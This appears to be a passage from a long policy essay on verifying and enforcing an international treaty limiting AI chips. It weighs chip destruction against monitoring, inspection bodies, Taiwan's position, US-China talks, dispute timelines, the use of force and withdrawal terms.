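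Inspectors would find verification easier if a site could run models but not train them. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking limits on training is arguably harder, though it would let some training continue. The *AI 2040* plan would start with inference only. Lui supports work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it alone. MIRI notes that most chips that run AI can also train it, and would prefer chips that can only do inference. Even then, according to Lifland, a model that a company serves to outside customers could do AI research and pass the results back to the company.

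### How ready is monitoring?

Monitoring isn't yet reliable enough to use against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues thought states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides trusted. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* gives one to two years for developing the technology.

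The field is still small; its *AViD Workshop 2026* drew just over 100 researchers and engineers in May. The experiments since then are encouraging, but Kimpson's used individual chips, and the disguises were ones a researcher thought of. A state's intelligence service would have more time and money to invent others.

A treaty signed now would therefore probably have to begin by shutting data centres down. The blogger David (in Somerville), who claims no expertise, suggests in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that monitoring tools are valuable because they would let the data centres reopen. That seems right, so spending money on these tools now would make a later agreement less costly.

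### The case for destruction

Inspectors need to verify a chip's destruction only once. By the earlier estimate, about 600 inspectors could oversee the shredding of 20 million chips in a year. If states instead gathered the chips at 200 sites, with two inspectors on duty at each site day and night, they would need 2,000 inspectors, because covering one post around the clock takes about five people. Over ten years, that is 20,000 inspector-years, compared with 600 for destruction. Cameras and alarms could reduce the number, but monitoring would still have to continue every year, and a government could end it by expelling the inspectors.

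Shredding also has the advantage that it can't be undone. If an agreement collapses after five years, chips in storage can be running again within weeks, while a state that shredded its chips has to make or buy new ones. This advantage is smaller if chip factories are still running at full speed.

Destruction is also attractive because it works with existing technology. Inspectors need test benches, scales, cameras and shredders, and they learn almost nothing about the owner's models or customers. It would be reckless to let large clusters keep running on the promise of a reliable monitoring system in two years, but that is as much a reason to switch the chips off in the meantime as to shred them.

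### The case against it

Destroying chips means losing everything people could have done with them. A chip that could train a dangerous model could also help discover medicines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that people designing a halt must consider how to preserve AI's benefits, along with political viability and the ability to reverse the halt once AI is safe. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* website, says that keeping existing chips running only weak AI systems such as ChatGPT would be a challenge, but not an insurmountable one.

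Owners also have less reason to declare a chip that they know inspectors will shred. Suppose a chip is worth v to its owner, inspectors have a chance p of finding it if the owner hides it, and the owner then loses the chip and pays a fine F. On average:

value of hiding = (1 − p)v − pF

If the chance p of a hidden chip being found is 30% and the fine equals the chip's value v, hiding the chip is worth 0.4v to its owner. Destruction without compensation leaves the owner with nothing, so the owner hides the chip. If the chip keeps 80% of its value under monitoring, the owner does better by declaring it. A government could also persuade companies to hand over chips by paying them more than 0.4v for each one. Payment is unlikely to persuade a government that wants the chips for its own military, because that government may value them at many times their price.

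States are also wary of giving up something permanently when the other side might cheat or leave. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges in monitored storage and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later reinstalled some of the stored centrifuges, but it couldn't use the reactor core again. A government would probably consider this difference when deciding whether to destroy its chips.

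States could reduce this risk by destroying chips in stages. If each side shredded 5% of its original stock at a time and waited for inspectors to confirm that the other had done the same, neither would fall far behind if the other stopped. The process would take longer, though, and in the meantime both sides would either keep their remaining chips switched off or go on using them.

Being able to switch chips back on quickly can itself be dangerous. In 1962 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a crisis in a disarmed world could set off a race to rearm. Two states with millions of switched-off chips would be in a similar position, because each might switch its chips on for fear that the other was about to. Destroying the chips would slow that race, provided that both sides had really destroyed them.

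### Chips that nobody declared

None of these measures affects undeclared chips. The invented state could shred, store, switch off or monitor the 9,000 chips on its list, and the 1,000 undeclared chips in its warehouse would be just as dangerous. Lifland describes using unmonitored compute as a way to attack essentially any plan for slowing AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which presents a design for recording all the traffic in a cluster, excludes undeclared chips from its scope. Strict monitoring at large sites may encourage cheating elsewhere, since MIRI expects cheaters to respond by spreading training over many smaller sites.

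How much hidden chips matter depends partly on whether the declared chips are destroyed or switched off. Suppose two states have 10 million chips each and agree to destroy 90%. The honest state keeps 1 million. The other hides 500,000, declares 9.5 million and keeps 950,000 of those, for a total of 1.45 million, 45% more than the honest state. If both had switched off all their declared chips instead, the honest state could switch its 10 million back on within days of discovering the cheating. That threat might deter some cheaters, but restarting the chips would come too late if the cheater had already used its hidden chips to train a dangerous model.

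Switching off all AI chips makes one part of the search easier. Any building full of working AI chips is then a violation, so inspectors don't have to work out what the chips are doing. If lawful AI data centres are still running, a secret one can pass as an ordinary business.

### Locks and shared switches

Locks on chips could offer a compromise between destroying the chips and trusting their owners. They would enforce an agreement's rules as well as check compliance. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes two kinds from a 2024 RAND report. With "offline licensing", a chip works only if it has a licence. If licences expired every week, the chips of a state that left the agreement would stop working within days, without anyone entering the building where they are kept. A "fixed set" limits which chips can connect to one another, so that nobody can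 assemble them into a large cluster.

Every arrangement for controlling the licences has a drawback. If a chip needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments to run, either can shut down the other's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. If both have to approve a shutdown, a government that is cheating can block it. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. A vote among, say, seven states would prevent one government from acting alone, but the United States and China would have to accept that the others might outvote them.

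A lock also has to withstand attempts to break it by the state that owns the chips. A state with a million locked chips can take thousands of them apart to look for a flaw, and one flaw might unlock them all. Most chips now in use weren't designed with such locks, so a treaty that relied on locks would have to wait for a new generation of chips and retire the old ones.

Shared switches on the power supply would be cruder but could work with today's chips. Each side could control a breaker on the cables into the other's data centres, housed in a sealed box watched by cameras. The owner could run a new cable around the box, but this would take time and probably show up on the cameras. The switch wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing, so it would need monitoring as well, but it could stop them faster than a diplomatic protest could.

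States could also use these options in sequence. They could switch off all their large clusters on the first day, reopen each site once its monitoring had withstood serious attempts to cheat it, and shred the chips at sites that never passed. Only chips that inspectors could not safely leave running would be permanently lost. Owners would also have a reason to help inspectors, because their sites would earn nothing while idle.

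## Who would inspect, and what would follow a violation?

Someone would have to decide when a data centre's monitoring was good enough for it to reopen, and whether a missing crate was a violation or a clerical error. Governments could give this work to a treaty organisation with its own inspectors, send their own officials to inspect each other's sites, or leave it to national regulators audited by outsiders. All three have some precedent in arms control.

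### Choosing the inspectors

The OPCW and the IAEA, both treaty organisations, are small. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends around €80 million a year. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, but most of them work on things other than inspection, such as reactor safety and medicine. It spends somewhat over €150 million a year on inspections and employs roughly 300 inspectors, who cover more than 700 declared facilities with the help of some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

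By the previous section's estimate, watching 200 data centres day and night would take 2,000 inspectors, nearly seven times as many as the IAEA has. At $200,000 each, they would cost $400 million a year, less than 0.1% of what 20 million H100s cost in 2025. Recruitment would probably be harder than funding, because people who understand AI chips can earn far more in industry. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would pay the whole budget, so either could cripple the inspectorate by paying late.

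Smaller countries would probably prefer international inspectors to American or Chinese ones, but one country can still use international inspections to spy. In 1999, press reports revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the charge much harder to dismiss.

Under reciprocal inspection, each government relies on its own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that those inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25 by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but that no instrument exists to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. This is a serious problem for rules about what models may do and a much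 smaller one for an agreement about chips, which inspectors can count, test and shred.

Reciprocal inspection between the United States and China would leave out Taiwan, South Korea and every other country that makes or owns chips. Chinese inspectors would also have many more sites to visit than American inspectors, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the European Union, the United States and China already have oversight bodies that audit AI developers, but that self-reporting can't replace outside verification. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, says that regulators in China can lack the independence or power to uphold even national law. It still suggests a possible model in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside two Chinese agencies.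 This is a fairly weak precedent, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which facilities to offer for inspection.

Argentina and Brazil have combined all three approaches since 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants through a joint agency that works with both governments' regulators. The IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions. A chip treaty could copy this, with American and Chinese inspectors checking each other's sites, national regulators keeping the registers, and international staff witnessing those checks and inspecting sites in all other countries.

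Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would coordinate inspections, while the United States and China each ran a separate verification effort using their own intelligence services. The body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered, so a South Korean memory maker would have to let both see its production data. The company would be more likely to cooperate if the body passed on only totals and discrepancies and kept the raw data for disputes.

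### What managed access could protect

Managed access lets inspectors check a site while its owner shields unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

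In 2004, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende to keep inspectors from seeing their design. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors see the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. The inspectors could still account for the uranium, because they knew how much went in and came out.

The same approach would suit much of the work on chips:

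| Secret | What inspectors need | What the owner can hide | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | A performance test, and the type of chip on each registered mask | Most of the circuit layout | An inspector steals a chip or photographs a mask |
| Factory processes | Counts of wafers, memory stacks and rejects | Temperatures, gases and timings | Rivals learn the factory's yield |
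| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Nothing, if the chips are off or about to be shredded | The disks, which the owner can remove first | Equipment for monitoring running chips leaks data |
| Military data centres | The number of chips and whether they are training a model | Almost everything else | The state uses the secrecy to hide a banned training run |

Model weights are easy to protect during destruction but hard to protect during monitored use. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a possible solution called privacy-preserving computation. One side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can check that the program ran correctly but sees only the result. The two sides could do this in the jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. An operator could still leave a training run out of the data, so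 inspectors would also need network taps.

Military sites are harder to inspect. Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that this would make the agreement easier to accept, but concede that other states might consider it unfair. A state that wanted to cheat would also know to put its secret project at one of these sites. Limiting the total number of chips at sensitive sites would reduce the danger, but the limit would have to be very low, because about 80 H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in a year at the training speed assumed earlier. Armed forces would surely want more chips than that, so states may have to either open their military AI clusters to inspectors or give them up.

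### Taiwan

Taiwan probably couldn't sign a chip treaty, because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues want to copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, which avoids this problem. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. Its three-way inspection agreement with the IAEA and the United States dates from 1971, and inspections continued after the IAEA recognised Beijing as the government of China.

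The arrangement shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its legal status. Its record as a safeguard is mixed. Taiwan secretly worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Inspections raised suspicions, but the work ended in 1988 only after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence. Washington could then insist that the work stop, because Taiwan depended on it for weapons and reactor fuel. TSMC depends on foreign lithography machines, so outsiders would have some power to enforce a chip agreement there too.

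China had little need to inspect Taiwan's reactors itself, but it would want direct evidence from the factories that make most American AI chips. Taiwan would be very reluctant to admit inspectors from a government that claims to rule it. International staff could inspect the factories instead, if Beijing trusted their reports. Taiwan would also have no seat on the council, where China could veto decisions about TSMC. If the treaty required dismantling the factories, Taiwan would lose the industry that gives other countries one of their stronger reasons to defend it.

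### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they are a long way from inspecting each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. The governments did agree to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, neither of which provides for inspections.

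Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes continuing mistrust, including accusations of AI theft.

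Some people in both countries want verification to go further. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing called for evidence in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls off the table. They advise against seeking an arms-control-style deal and, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. Vice President JD Vance has given a different reason for American caution. AI Frontiers reports that when asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not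 pause too. Verification is meant to address that worry, so his remark also supports developing it.

The most direct joint work so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. It sets out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers want governments to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and that finding acceptable arrangements will require work with officials and industry. The paper addresses shared safety commitments, which are far less demanding than giving up chips. Still, it is encouraging that researchers from both countries agreed on a common framework, and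 jointly developed test equipment would be useful under almost any chip treaty.

Britain has proposed a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, for its G20 presidency in 2027. Its four principles, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), include letting independent experts check whether developers are managing AI's risks. The announcement mentions neither limits on chips nor an international inspectorate. Britain has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which could supply trained inspectors. But, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues, the effort needs both the United States and China to join.

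### A disputed finding

Suppose the two countries have signed the MIRI draft, and the invented state with 1,000 hidden H100s is a member of the governing council. It moves the chips from its warehouse to an old aluminium smelter and starts training a model. At the speed assumed earlier, the model will reach MIRI's limit in about 29 days. An informant reports the site on the fifth day. The steps might then go like this:

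| Day | Event | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts | |
| 5 | The informant contacts a rival government | Assumption |
| 8 | The rival raises a formal concern | Assumes three days of checking |
| 13 | The accused state must explain itself | Five days, under Article XI |
| 15 | The council approves a challenge inspection | Assumption |
| 16 | Inspectors enter the smelter | 24 hours, under Article X |
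| 20 | Inspectors deliver their findings | Assumption |
| 29 | Training reaches the limit | |

This leaves nine days to judge the findings and stop the training, which would be very fast for arms control. An accuser could save several days by requesting an inspection immediately. The draft also lets foreign officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24-hour wait, which would make it harder to drive the chips away. But the timetable depends on the cluster being small and the informant reporting promptly. With 2,000 chips, training would finish before the council had approved the inspection, and with 5,000 it would finish before the rival had raised its concern.

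An accused state that sits on the council could also stop the inspection altogether, because the MIRI draft requires the council to approve each inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, only a three-quarters vote can block a request. The draft also requires consensus to find that someone has broken the agreement. An appeal to the UN Security Council wouldn't help against the United States or China, since both have a veto there.

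Formally, the institution could do almost nothing against the two countries whose chips matter most. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country using its own intelligence to judge whether the other has complied, and being free to respond if it has not.

During the Cold War and after it, the superpowers usually handled disputes over violations directly with each other, and the process was slow. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. International bodies have not been much quicker. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, but the IAEA's board did not formally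 find Iran in non-compliance until 2005, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, such delays would be less dangerous in disputes about new factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, so a dispute of this kind could last several years without disaster. A dispute about hidden chips would still have to end within weeks.

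A better rule would give each council member the right to a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would discourage frivolous requests. A technical panel could decide what inspectors had found, and governments would decide only what to do about it. Governments could also agree in advance that a state that refused entry would face an immediate consequence, such as losing power to some of its declared data centres through the shared switches described earlier. This would put pressure on the state without requiring proof of the original accusation.

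### Force and honest declarations

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A state could take these actions without waiting for the council if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or about to try.

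The article sets conditions for an attack. Except in an emergency, governments must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must limit harm to civilians, publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions, and the council reviews it afterwards. The council works by consensus, so an attacker with a seat on it could presumably block any criticism. It also seems very unlikely that a nuclear power would accept the bombing of its data centres without retaliating, so the threat would be more credible against weaker states.

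The threat of military strikes might also discourage states from declaring their chips honestly, because rivals could use the declarations to choose targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. States would remember June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. Within weeks the country suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

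Scher and colleagues reply that the threat of force exists whether or not a treaty mentions it. Most treaties leave it implicit. Scher and colleagues would rather state it openly, because that makes the consequences of cheating clearer and allows the treaty to restrict the use of force. They also think deterrence has to work on leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their declared strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. But both countries also had missile submarines at sea that the other couldn't easily find, and a state that declared all its data centres would have no such reserve.

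The effect on honesty depends on which chips a state expects others to attack. In the previous section's example, hiding a chip worth v was worth 0.4v to its owner, while declaring it for monitored use was worth 0.8v. If a is the chance that someone destroys the declared chip anyway, then:

value of declaring = 0.8v × (1 − a)

Declaring remains better as long as a is below 50%. If the threat of force doubles the penalty for hiding, from v to 2v, and the chance of discovery is still 30%, hiding is worth only 0.7v − 0.6v = 0.1v, and declaring is better unless a exceeds 87.5%. Threatening force only against hidden chips therefore encourages honesty, but the threat discourages honesty if states come to believe that declared sites are likely targets too.

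The treaty could make this distinction explicit by forbidding attacks on declared sites for as long as inspectors have full access. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Nobody verifies the lists, but the exchanges have continued through several armed clashes. Article XII would need narrower wording to offer the same protection, because a rival could claim that almost any large data centre was about to be misused.

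### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", a phrase borrowed from earlier arms control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or destroy all its AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would remain subject to Protective Actions.

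Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. He considers a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up with the members and is starting to build a data centre to hold the chips. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. His proposal assumes that members can't physically stop each other's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. He warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

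That warning applies strongly to Article XV. A government that wanted to leave because it feared an outsider's AI project would first have to give up the means to compete with it. It would probably prefer to cheat, or to leave without meeting the conditions. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with immediate effect, although the treaty requires three months' notice. Finke notes that the United Nations still doesn't recognise the withdrawal. Years of sanctions haven't made North Korea give up its weapons.

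Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as keeping important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. Few governments would trust a host that much. A notice period would also do little if the departing state could ignore it and switch its chips back on the same day. If the chips had already been destroyed and the factories dismantled, even four months' notice would probably be enough, because the state would still be years away from making replacements.
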